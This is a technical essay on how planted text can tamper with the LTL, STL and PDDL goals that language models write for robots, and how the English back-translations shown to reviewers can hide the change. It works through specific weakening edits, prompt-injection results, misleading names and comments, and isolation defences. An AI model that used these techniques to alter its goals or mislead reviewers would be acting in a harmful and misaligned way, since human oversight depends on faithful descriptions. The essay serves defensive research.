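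The tampered alarm rule requires almost nothing. If the alarm is silent at even one moment, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is satisfied, whatever happens when the alarm sounds.

Swapping U and W in the translation of "until" can do harm in either direction. For the crate, W removes the requirement that anyone ever signs. For a ban such as "stay out of the cold room until the supervisor approves", W is the natural reading, and U adds the requirement that the supervisor must approve at some point. A solver would then look for a way to get the approval, or report that the goal is impossible if the robot can't influence the approval.

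`GF charging` lets the robot work between visits to the charger, while `FG charging` eventually keeps it there permanently, so this change stops the work instead of making it more dangerous. The two formulas differ on infinite traces, but on any nonempty finite trace both require only that the robot be charging in the last state. In an experiment in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learning program returned `FG a` where the target was `GF a`, and on finite traces the two differed only on the empty trace. A reviewer can't tell from the English translation which kind of trace the solver assumes.

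The formulas with the light and the horn differ only in their brackets. Neither is a weaker version of the other. A trace in which the light is on at first and the horn later replaces it satisfies the original goal but violates the tampered one.

"Or" can also weaken a rule in a way that is hard to see even in exact English. This happened with the hazard-light requirement from Ye and Yin, where either a switch or an emergency call must start the lights. In one round the translator joined two rules with "or":

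`(switch → flash) ∨ (call → flash)`

Leaving out its outer G and half-second deadline, the changed formula is equivalent to `(switch ∧ call) → flash`, so the lights have to flash only if both events happen at the same moment. The back-translation correctly stated that at least one of the two rules must hold. The simulated user rejected it, but many people would not work out from that sentence that pressing the switch alone no longer has any effect.

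### Windows, thresholds and units

STL adds numbers that an attacker can change, and the time windows can also move.

| Goal | Tampered goal | Loose English for both | Exact English for the tampered goal | Separating trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G[0,600] closed` | `G[0,60] closed` | The gate stays closed while the robot unloads. | The gate is closed for the next 60 seconds. | The gate opens after two minutes. |
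| `G(at_gate → F[0,3] beacon)` | `G[0,3](at_gate → beacon)` | Within three seconds, the beacon is on if the robot is at the gate. | During the first three seconds of the job, the beacon is on whenever the robot is at the gate. | The robot reaches the gate after a minute and the beacon stays off. |
| `G(distance < 1.5 → stopped)` | `G(distance < 0.15 → stopped)` | The robot is stopped whenever a person is close. | The robot is stopped whenever a person is less than 15 centimetres away. | A person passes one metre away and the robot keeps moving. |
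| `G(speed_kmh < 2)` | `G(speed_mps < 2)` | The speed stays below 2. | The speed stays below 2 metres per second. | The robot drives at 5 kilometres per hour. |

The tampered beacon rule counts the three seconds from the start of the job instead of from each arrival at the gate. Translators also make this error when no one has tampered with the rule. One requirement in Ye and Yin's test was that a parking planner become active within two seconds whenever a car reaches a certain zone. A translator with three billion parameters wrote a formula that applied only during the first two seconds of the drive. The back-translation began with "Throughout the first 2 seconds", the simulated user objected, and the third formula was right. The same translator made the same mistake on a very similar requirement about route guidance and repeated the wrong formula in all ten rounds.

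Exact numbers help only if the reader can compare them with the request. Another of Ye and Yin's requirements was to clean every day from 10:00 to 10:30, and the translator produced a window from 36,000 to 36,180 seconds after midnight. The back-translator converted this to 10:00 to 10:03, which makes the error obvious. If it had left the window in seconds, the sentence would have been just as accurate, but the reader would have had to know that 10:30 is 37,800 seconds after midnight.

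Units are harder, because an STL formula compares a signal with a number that has no unit. For an irrigation system whose water pressure had to stay between 200 and 400 kilopascals, the formula contained only the two numbers and a signal called `water_pressure`. The simulated user complained about the unit, and the translator fixed this by switching to a signal called `water_pressure_kpa`. A back-translator that sees only the formula can't report a unit unless the signal's name includes it.

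### Planning goals

Because a plain PDDL goal concerns only the final state, a single final state is enough to separate two goals.

| Goal | Tampered goal | Loose English for both | Exact English for the tampered goal | Separating final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (at crate1 dock-b) (at robot1 home))` | `(at crate1 dock-b)` | The delivery to dock B is complete. | Crate 1 is at dock B. | Crate 1 and the robot are both at dock B. |
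| `(and (at crate1 dock-b) (at robot1 home))` | `(or (at crate1 dock-b) (at robot1 home))` | Goals: crate 1 at dock B, robot at home. | Crate 1 is at dock B, or the robot is at home, or both. | The robot is at home and crate 1 is in storage. |
| `(forall (?c - crate) (at ?c dock-b))` | `(exists (?c - crate) (at ?c dock-b))` | Crates are at dock B. | At least one crate is at dock B. | Crate 1 is at dock B and crate 2 is in storage. |
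| `(at crate1 dock-b)` | `(at crate1 dock-c)` | Crate 1 is at the loading dock. | Crate 1 is at dock C. | Crate 1 is at dock C. |

A list of goals hides a change from "and" to "or", because most people assume that everything on a list must happen. English plurals also hide swaps between "forall" and "exists". A swapped object name can go unnoticed if the back-translator replaces the identifier with a friendlier description.

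### Two changes to the warehouse goals, step by step

The warehouse robot has to deliver a crate and must never be in the cold room while someone is in there. Suppose the attacker adds one condition, `carrying`, which is true while the robot has a crate:

- Original: `F delivered ∧ G(occupied → ¬in_cold_room)`
- Tampered: `F delivered ∧ G(occupied ∧ carrying → ¬in_cold_room)`

"Deliver the crate and keep out of the cold room when people are in there" could describe either formula. Suppose the robot drops off the crate and then takes a short cut through the occupied cold room. For each state, the table lists the true statements and the value of the part of each formula inside G.

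| State | True statements | `occupied → ¬in_cold_room` | `occupied ∧ carrying → ¬in_cold_room` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `carrying` | true | true |
| 2 | `delivered`, `occupied` | true | true |
| 3 | `occupied`, `in_cold_room` | **false** | true |
| 4 and later | none | true | true |

State 2 satisfies `F delivered` in both goals, so the difference lies in state 3. There, the robot is in an occupied room, which breaks the original rule. The tampered rule doesn't apply because the robot is no longer carrying anything. The trace therefore violates the original goal but satisfies the tampered one.

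The other change moves a bracket in the stopping rule:

- Original: `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)`
- Tampered: `(G[0,600] near) → F[0,2] stopped`

Either formula can be translated fluently as "For the next ten minutes, if a person is near, the robot stops within two seconds." Suppose a worker walks up to the robot 100 seconds into the job and stays for ten seconds, but the robot doesn't stop until second 105. The original formula's condition applies at every moment of the ten minutes. At second 100 a person is near, so the robot must be stopped at some moment between seconds 100 and 102. It isn't, so the formula is false.

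The "if" part of the tampered formula requires a person to be near at every moment of the ten minutes. Nobody was near at second 0, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the robot does. If someone stood beside the robot for all ten minutes, the robot would only have to stop once in the first two seconds and could then drive on.

Both formulas contain the same signals, operators and numbers, so a reviewer who checks each item against the request will find them all. Ye and Yin describe a similar problem in the errors that remained in their nested formulas, where every signal and value can be correct but apply to the wrong period of time.

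### Why omissions are harder to notice

Deleting a clause weakens a goal. Any behaviour that satisfied the full goal also satisfies what is left, so every statement in an exact back-translation of the remainder is also true of the user's request. A reviewer who reads the English line by line, asking "Did I want this?", will answer yes each time. A goal with the wrong dock is easier to catch, because the translation shows a statement the user never asked for, such as "crate 1 is at dock C".

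To catch an omission, the reviewer has to start from the request and look for each part of it in the English. This is slower, and the reviewer has to remember the request or have it in front of them. An extra condition such as `carrying` is somewhere in between, because it weakens the rule just as a deletion does but leaves a visible word in the English, unless the back-translator drops it.

One requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa tested was that the user who starts a call may talk and all other users may only listen. Just eight of the 30 formulas for this requirement were right. Typical wrong formulas covered the talker but not the listeners, or the other way round. Either omission is easy to overlook, because an English version of the remaining half would read like a fair summary of a short requirement.

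A longer example comes from Ye and Yin. A robot was to stay still in a room for 15 minutes from 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes, and keep its speed below two metres per second throughout. The translator's first formula had the wrong operator and unit in the rule about staying still, and it left out the other three rules. By the fourth round the first rule was correct, but the other three were still missing after the tenth. The back-translation was accurate, so a person who judged only that sentence would have found nothing wrong with it. The simulated user kept rejecting it only because it compared each version with the full request.

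### How well language models keep these meanings apart

Most tests have models write formulas rather than describe them. In April 2026, Danso, Hasan and colleagues reported in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* that models were better at the form of LTL than at its meaning. They gave seven models 306 requirements from a collection built around common misunderstandings of LTL and 141 from textbooks, along with the basic statements to use in the formulas. A model checker found that, on average, 24.4% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. The best combination of model and prompt reached 72%. Its prompt had the model complete Python code that builds the formula from one component per operator. Typical errors were wrong operator scope, wrong nesting, and confusion of G with F, all of which appear in the tables above.

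The seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and current ones score much higher on short robot commands. But Danso and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 of the requirements, and those results show whether its errors made the formulas weaker or stronger. With no examples in the prompt, the percentages correspond to 54 formulas that could be compared. Of these, 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were strictly weaker, four were strictly stronger and 11 were neither. Danso and colleagues interpret a similar but smaller imbalance in their main results as a tendency to over-specify. By their own definitions, though, the more frequent error is a formula implied by the reference, and therefore weaker. If accidental errors mostly loosen the goal, an attacker's loosened goal will look like an ordinary mistake.

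Another task in the same study is closer to back-translation because the model had to read a formula instead of writing one. Given a formula and a trace, it had to decide whether the trace satisfied the formula. With the shortest prompts, models accepted 41% of the traces that broke the formula, and with the Python version they accepted 18.7%. They were reliable on formulas with a single operator, such as `F x` or `G x`, and most errors involved several nested operators. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors with the Python version, so the difficulty is not inherent in language models. The evidence is indirect, because a model might paraphrase a formula correctly symbol by symbol and still misjudge what it allows.

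No published study appears to score English descriptions of LTL or STL formulas operator by operator. Bayat and colleagues studied translation in the other direction, from English into LTL, and found that success fell as the size of the formula, the nesting depth of its time operators, the size of the matching automaton and the length of the English increased. None of these measures distinguishes G from F, or U from W.

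For English written from STL, Ye and Yin's data come closest. Their panel of models compared requests with back-translations and accepted all 81 correct formulas in a group with nested time operators. On a different set of cases, two models that compared the request directly with the formula accepted only 14 of 42 and 34 of 44. This suggests that a back-translation helps a judge recognise when a complicated formula is correct. It doesn't show how often the same judge would miss a wrong operator, because every formula in the group was correct.

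### Finding a behaviour that separates two goals

A tool can also show the reviewer a behaviour next to the sentence, with a question about whether it should be allowed. Anyone who works in the warehouse can answer a question like "May the robot enter the cold room while someone is in there, if it isn't carrying a crate?"

Given two candidate formulas, φ₁ and φ₂, a program can find a behaviour that distinguishes them by searching for a trace that satisfies `φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂` and, if there is none, one that satisfies `φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁`. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. A common method is to turn each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it, and to search a combination of the two. Even when traces are endless, the search can return one that consists of a beginning and a part that repeats for ever.

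Duret-Lutz's *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* describes a web page for the Spot library where students can enter two LTL formulas and get traces that distinguish them, if there are any. The page is also useful when two formulas look different but mean the same thing. For example, `b W (a U b)` is equivalent to `a U b`, so a reviewer who sees one where they expected the other has no reason to worry.

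Roy and Huang's method, for finite traces, is easy to follow by hand. After each state, the program rewrites both formulas into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Take `holding U signed` and `F signed`:

1. In the first state, the robot isn't holding the crate and nobody has signed. `holding U signed` is now false for good, while `F signed` still needs a signature.
2. In the second state, someone signs. `F signed` is now true, and `holding U signed` is still false.

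The two-state trace therefore separates the formulas. The program tries short traces first, so it finds one of the shortest traces that separate them. In the worst case, the search grows extremely fast with the length of the formulas, but most comparisons in Roy and Huang's experiment needed only a fixed pool of short traces.

The shortest trace isn't always the clearest. For the cold-room rule with the added `carrying`, a program could return a single state in which the crate counts as delivered and the robot is in the occupied cold room without a load. A reviewer might dismiss this as nonsense because it doesn't show how the crate got to the dock. Roy and Huang can restrict the search to traces that a model of the surroundings allows, which gives more believable examples and avoids pointless questions. In their simulated taxi world, for example, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually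 pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent, because a taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up.

Random examples are a poor substitute for this search. Roy and Huang tested 135 wrong formulas on random behaviour in their simulated environments. Sixty random runs exposed three of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. A reviewer shown a few sample plans would probably miss a careful change too, because the plans, like the random runs, may never reach the situation in which the two goals differ.

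### Drawing one goal as a timeline

A timeline display needs only one formula. *What's in a Name?*, by Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, presents ltl2timeline, which turns an LTL formula into an automaton, the automaton into an expression for the pattern of allowed states, and the expression into a drawing. Each node stands for one time step and contains the condition that must hold then. An egg-shaped node may repeat any finite number of times, including none, and a grey box repeats forever. Parallel lines show alternatives. Li and colleagues proved that the drawing represents exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

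`F a` is drawn as an egg with "not a", then a node with "a", then a grey box in which anything may happen. `G a` is drawn as a single grey box with "a", so a reader is unlikely to confuse the two. The drawing can also reveal an "and" that should be an "or". Li and colleagues compare two formulas, differing only in that symbol, for the requirement that p alternates at every step. The correct formula, with "or", produces two alternating timelines, while the one with "and" produces only a "start" node because no trace can satisfy it.

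A timeline is less useful for changes that don't involve time. Whether or not the cold-room rule had been tampered with, the timeline would show it as one grey box labelled with a condition in logical notation. The only sign of the attack would be an extra `¬carrying` in that condition, and a reviewer who can't read the formula can't read the label either. If a clause is missing, neither the drawing nor the English shows a gap.

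The program produced drawings for 85 of 91 formulas from real projects. The other six took too long or produced overly complicated drawings. Li and colleagues had not yet tested whether people understand the drawings and called for a user survey. They also think example traces are not enough to understand a formula, which is fair if the aim is to grasp its whole meaning. A separating trace only needs to settle one difference between two readings.

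### Learning the goal from questions

Roy and Huang use separating traces to learn a formula from scratch. The user labels a few traces as acceptable or not. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis. It compares the hypothesis with another formula on the list, finds a trace that separates them, and prompts the user to label it. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If the number of formulas it can compare with the hypothesis is unlimited, the program stops only when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis.

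The program can also display questions in plain language, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. If the answer is yes, it prompts for details. In one example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another. The program found the formula after 16 labelled traces with the hint that a delivery should follow each pickup, and after 20 without it.

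The experiment had 36 target formulas, 20 with unrestricted traces and 16 in small simulated worlds. A program that knew the right formula took the user's role. When the learner compared all rivals, it found the target in all 180 runs, using an average of 16.2 labelled traces for unrestricted targets and 12.5 in the simulated worlds. When it compared only the three top-ranked rivals, it could stop too early, and in the simulated worlds it found the target in 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals.

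The original cold-room goal has size 7 by Roy and Huang's count, which would make it one of the largest they tested. Targets of that size took about 21 labelled traces on average and 32 at most. That is too many questions for a single errand but may be acceptable for a safety rule that applies to every errand. The method can't yet handle much longer goals because the number of formulas grows too quickly. In one run, raising the size limit from eight to nine increased the number from about five million to 31 million. The tests used a simulated user who never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave a study with human users to future work.

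Planted text has little influence on such a learner, because the user supplies the labels and the candidates come from a systematic list. The hints are the weak point, since a language model may have to translate them into formulas, a step that Roy and Huang assumed but did not test. They did test wrong hints, which did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to compare first and still compared all rivals. When it used them to exclude formulas, success with unrestricted traces fell from 100 runs out of 100 to 74 or 58, depending on the type of hint. A tool that may face tampered text should therefore use hints only for ranking.

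### Where the second formula comes from

A tool that doesn't learn the goal from scratch still needs a second formula to compare with φ. If that formula comes from the translator that produced φ, the tool has the same weakness as ARTEMIS, because planted text may have put `carrying` into every candidate. If no trace separates the candidates, the tool may report that they agree, and the reviewer could easily take this as confirmation.

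A program could instead produce the alternatives from φ by undoing the changes in the tables one at a time. It would replace each F with G, move each bracket and drop each condition to the left of an arrow, then compute a separating trace for every variant that differs from φ. No one appears to have published a test of this. It should work for the tampered cold-room rule, because dropping `carrying` restores the original rule and the trace shows the robot without a load in an occupied room. The program wouldn't need a description of what the user wanted and would never read the planted text. But if the attacker deletes the whole rule, only `F delivered` is left, and none of its variants involves the cold room.

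## When the back-translating model has read the same planted text

A precise English description helps a reviewer only if it matches φ. When a language model writes the description, anything else in its input can make the description differ from the formula, including the planted text that altered the formula. Designers can choose what the back-translator reads, and this choice determines which attacks can alter the description the reviewer sees.

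No published experiment appears to have planted text in such a pipeline and compared the English descriptions with the LTL, STL or PDDL goals they describe. The conclusions below about back-translation are therefore inferences from how the model calls work. The measurements come from related tasks in which agents reported on their own work, models summarised code, or pairs of models answered the same questions.

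### Three ways to call the back-translator

The tampering changed the warehouse robot's stopping rule from `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)` to `G[0,2](near → F[0,2] stopped)`, which cut the ten minutes that the user asked for to two seconds. The table shows what could happen next. A fresh call is a new session that contains none of the earlier text.

| Arrangement | What the model reads besides φ | What the attacker can influence | What the reviewer may read |
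|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation as the forward translator | The request, the planted text and its own earlier output | The goal and the wording of its description | Whatever the attacker wants, most usefully the request in other words |
| Fresh call with request and formula | The request | The goal and the names in it | Either an accurate description or the request in other words |
| Fresh call with the formula alone | Nothing, or a glossary of names | The goal, the names and perhaps the glossary | "During the first two seconds, whenever a person is near, the robot stops within two seconds", unless a name or definition misleads |

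The tool from Cosler and colleagues uses the same conversation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition that provides the closest measurement of the risk. Participants planted text in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final message to the user. An attack on a back-translation has the same two parts, and the harmful action is writing the wrong φ.

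The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't carry over directly to back-translation. In seven of the 41 scenarios, the judges checked the action but not the message. Participants also saw the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But these are rates per attempt, and successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts. So a persistent attacker can expect to find a text that works, and may be able to leave it in a shared document where it affects many requests.

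Users in the competition scenarios could in principle have found the harmful action in the agent's log. Here the equivalent record is the formula, which the reviewer can't read.

### The same wrong sentence from two causes

Suppose the solver receives the tampered goal while the reviewer reads "For the next ten minutes, the robot stops within two seconds whenever a person is near." This could happen in two different ways.

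If the model writes the description in the same conversation as the formula, the planted text can make it shorten the window in the formula and then describe the window the user asked for instead of the shortened one. A fresh call that never receives the planted text prevents this misleading description.

The other cause is silent repair, which doesn't require any planted text at the description stage. Suppose a fresh model receives both the request and the tampered goal. The two have the same signals and the same two-second limit, and differ only in how long the rule applies. The request already describes almost everything in the formula fluently, so the model may rephrase the request and put the ten minutes back. It would do the same if the forward translator had made an honest mistake. Ye and Yin withhold the request from their back-translator for this reason.

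A developer can tell the two apart by having the model describe the same φ twice more in fresh calls that leave out the planted text, once with the request and once without it. If the description made with the request no longer mentions the ten minutes, the planted text was probably responsible. If only the description made without the request omits them, the model was repairing the goal.

Withholding the request makes the English harder to write. The formula contains `near` and `stopped`, but doesn't specify who is near or what has stopped. The request does, which is a sensible reason to include it in the prompt. Without it, the back-translator needs a glossary to avoid stilted phrases such as "near is true".

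### How often models describe what they expected

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to silent repair in computer programs. The researchers made a small change to a working program so that it behaved differently. A model then explained the original and the changed version, each in a fresh session, and the researchers checked whether they could identify the change by comparing the explanations. For 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%.

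Some of the misses were vague, because neither explanation mentioned the detail that had changed. In others, the model repaired the code by describing it as if the change had not been made. In one example from a separate set of programs, a sorting routine normally splits a list if it has more than one element. The researchers reversed the comparison, so that the routine split only lists with fewer than one element. GPT-4 still wrote that it checks whether the length is greater than one. The scores count both kinds of miss, so they overstate how often the models repaired the code.

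GPT-5.2 revealed 92% of changed values and 88% of changed operators, but only 76% of removed, duplicated or moved statements. If formulas behave similarly, a back-translator would be more likely to report a shortened time window than a missing clause, which is already the kind of change reviewers find hardest to notice. Length may matter too, since in the other set of programs GPT-4 revealed 76.5% of changes to single functions but 17.3% of changes to programs with several parts running at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

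The models in this study had no request to copy from and apparently relied on familiar algorithms and on names such as `merge_sort`. A warehouse rule has no textbook version, so a model that reads only the formula may repair less than these figures suggest. A model that also reads the request can copy the intended version and may repair more, but nobody seems to have measured either case.

The same method would work for formulas. A developer could take a few hundred correct goals, alter each by swapping G for F, shortening a window or dropping a condition, and check whether the English changes to match. Running the test with and without the request in the prompt would measure silent repair directly.

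In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's explanation revealed a change, it also flagged the change with words such as "bug" or "should be". A note that a stopping rule lasting two seconds looks like a mistake would help a reviewer. But the model can only flag goals that look odd, so it would miss an ordinary one such as delivering a crate to dock C.

### What still reaches a model that reads only the formula

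#### Names

Even without the request and the conversation, a formula contains words such as `near` and `in_cold_room`. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested how strongly such words affect how a model interprets code. They replaced the names in each program with names from an unrelated program, without changing the program's behaviour. The model then chose between a correct description and a description of the unrelated program.

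| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do better. The pattern is still informative, because three of the four lost almost no points when the names were meaningless but more than 20 when the names were wrong.

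Names mattered much less when the code contained the answer. In another test, the models had to state a variable's type, which they could work out from nearby lines. A misleading name changed their accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

A formula's operators, brackets and numbers are all visible, so a bad name should do little harm to a careful reading of `G[0,2]`. But the formula doesn't define `near`, so even a perfect back-translator has to assume the name is accurate.

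Code gives a model more information to work from, but the model may still keep a wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 programs with deliberately wrong names. The model corrected the names when the code was readable but kept them when it had to restore scrambled code, including in all nine runs whose prompts told it to check the names. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it used the wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment. Changing the task worked better than telling the model to check the names. When the prompt called for a fresh implementation, wrong names survived in 20% of runs on one program and in none on the other. The study was small, and one person both designed the tests and scored the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

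A developer could replace the names in a formula with p, q and r before the model reads it, and have an ordinary program insert approved phrases afterwards. This would stop names from influencing how the model reads the logic, but it wouldn't protect the list of phrases from tampering. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that without names, a model's summary of a program turned into line-by-line narration. That is close to what a reviewer of a formula needs, although it doesn't help someone who wants the gist of a program.

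#### Comments and glossaries

A PDDL domain file can contain comments, which the solver ignores but a language model reads. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inserted false comments into short programs and had 17 models predict their output. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on average. On the two test sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost six and seven points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 17 and 34. Three reasoning models were generally less affected by misleading changes to the code but used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions.

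Comments are the easiest of these channels to close, because a parser can delete them before the model reads the file. Glossary definitions have to stay, since the back-translator needs them to write readable English, but a developer can limit how many the model receives. Balyo and colleagues made a similar change to their forward translator's prompt, replacing the whole problem file with a list of objects and types. A back-translator needs even less: the formula and the definitions of the names in it, taken from a copy the attacker can't edit.

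#### A shared document store

A fresh call isn't isolated if the model can look things up. To turn `dock-b` into "the loading dock on the north side", a back-translator might search the company's documents and retrieve a page the attacker wrote. Both translators could read the same fake document this way, like those Wang planted for planners.

The planted page can mislead a model without containing anything that looks like an instruction. Liu and colleagues planted false records in the same format as the genuine ones, so a filter that searches for commands would find nothing. No one seems to have measured how often one planted page misleads both a forward translator and a separate back-translator.

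### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Even a back-translator that reads only the formula, with names replaced by placeholders, may make the same mistakes as the forward translator, because the two models may have been trained on similar text. If both confuse "until" with "weak until", the English will match the request even though the formula doesn't.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

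FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

FA is the rate of false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p₁ and p₂ are both 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept 1% of false claims. In one of their tests, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At the same 10% rates, these correlations would raise false agreement to 4.2% and 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate in the same-family pair would lower the 4.2% to 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate model helps more than a model from a different family.

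The actual measurements, on 15 open-weight models, gave a similar result. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to infer each model's verdict from its internal activations. With the first, false agreement was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. With the second, mixing families was slightly worse, with false agreement at 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

The formula also suggests what changes under attack, although this goes beyond the setting they studied. Here the false claim is "φ means what the user asked for". If planted text always succeeds in altering the goal, p₁ is 1 and the term with ρ is zero, so the correlation between the models' ordinary errors no longer matters. FA then equals p₂, the rate at which the back-translator misdescribes the change the attacker chose. The attacker may be able to raise that rate by trying many altered goals on a publicly available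 model beforehand and keeping one that it describes badly.

For accidental mistakes, using a second vendor helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models more likely to share errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons why vendor names are weak evidence of independence: companies train on overlapping public text, build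 on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors are probably less correlated on formulas, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas a model can read a formula's logic directly and no later event can change it.

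Choosing models by their behavior works somewhat better than counting vendors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well the texts compressed together, then picked groups of five models whose answers shared little structure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, which is useful but leaves the models' errors far from independent.

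A second vendor's model should help most when planted text exploits a weakness of one model. The competition organisers released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They also found strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the protection is partial. Changing vendors does not help against a false glossary entry, a misleading name or a planted page in a shared store, because the new model receives the same words. It also does not remove the cause of silent repair if the request is still in the prompt, though some models may be less prone to it.

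### A model shielded from the user's prompt

RoboGuard, the defence described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, shows how much isolation can achieve when a model whose output matters for safety never reads the attacker's text. The paper's attacks came through the user's prompt, which the attacker can't alter in the warehouse case, but the same principle applies.

The shielded model writes its LTL safety rules from the robot's map and three fixed principles: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. If the planner's plan breaks a rule, an ordinary program discards it and keeps only the safety rules.

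In simulation, the strongest prepared attack produced harmful behaviour 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could watch both the map and the guard's internal rules and adjust the prompt, the rate was 5.2%. The improvement came from restricting what the shielded model read, combined with a program that enforced its rules. It didn't depend on a second vendor, since the planner and the shielded model both ran on GPT-4o.

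RoboGuard writes formulas but doesn't translate them back into English for a reviewer, so these figures don't measure how faithful a back-translation would be. Its rules are also independent of the user's request. A rule against harming people might keep the robot away from a worker even after someone has tampered with the stopping rule, but it wouldn't block a delivery to dock C.

An attacker could still exploit the map, and the RoboGuard paper acknowledges that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. In the paper's tests, the attacker could at most see the map, not edit it. In one physical test, a prompt directed the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no safety rule. It added one when the robot discovered the person, in time to prevent the collision. An attacker who could keep that person off the map would probably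 have prevented RoboGuard from writing the rule.

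## Rendering formulas by fixed rules and tying the text to the goal that runs

A rule-based renderer is an ordinary program that prints a fixed English phrase for each symbol in a formula, as the tool from Bayat and colleagues does. Because it contains no language model, it can't follow planted instructions. It also can't silently repair a goal to match the request, because the request isn't part of its input. But poorly chosen phrases can give a safe goal and a dangerous one the same sentence, and even a perfect sentence offers no protection if the solver then receives a different goal.

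### From formula to sentence

The renderer first parses the formula into a tree. In the warehouse stopping rule, `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)`, G is at the top and the arrow is below it. The arrow's left branch is `near` and its right branch is F, with `stopped` under F. The renderer works upward from the names at the bottom and applies one rule per symbol. In the table, A and B stand for parts it has already turned into English.

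| Formula | English |
|---|---|
| A name, such as `near` | The phrase for that name in a glossary |
| `¬A` | it is false that [A] |
| `A ∧ B` | both [A] and [B] |
| `A ∨ B` | either [A] or [B] or both |
| `A → B` | if [A], then [B] |
| `G[a,b] A` | at every moment from a to b seconds later, [A] |
| `F[a,b] A` | at one or more moments from a to b seconds later, [A] |

"Later" counts from the moment that the surrounding phrase describes or, in the outermost phrase, from the start of the job. The stopping rule takes four steps:

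1. The glossary turns `near` into "a person is near" and `stopped` into "the robot is stopped".
2. The rule for F gives "at one or more moments from 0 to 2 seconds later, [the robot is stopped]".
3. The rule for the arrow puts "if [a person is near], then" in front of that phrase.
4. The rule for G puts "at every moment from 0 to 600 seconds later" in front of the whole.

The next table shows the result, along with the two tampered versions of this goal from earlier sections.

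| Goal | Sentence |
|---|---|
| `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)` | At every moment from 0 to **600** seconds later, [if [a person is near], then [at one or more moments from 0 to 2 seconds later, [the robot is stopped]]]. |
| `G[0,2](near → F[0,2] stopped)` | At every moment from 0 to **2** seconds later, [if [a person is near], then [at one or more moments from 0 to 2 seconds later, [the robot is stopped]]]. |
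| `(G[0,600] near) → F[0,2] stopped` | If [at every moment from 0 to 600 seconds later, [a person is near]], then [at one or more moments from 0 to 2 seconds later, [the robot is stopped]]. |

Shortening the window changes one number in the sentence, and moving the bracket changes only the word order. Both changes appear in the text because the program copies every number and every level of nesting from the tree. The text is stiff, though, and a hurried reviewer could still miss a 2 where there should be a 600.

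### When two goals share a sentence

For a renderer R and any two goals φ and ψ, the property that matters is:

R(φ) = R(ψ) implies φ ≡ ψ

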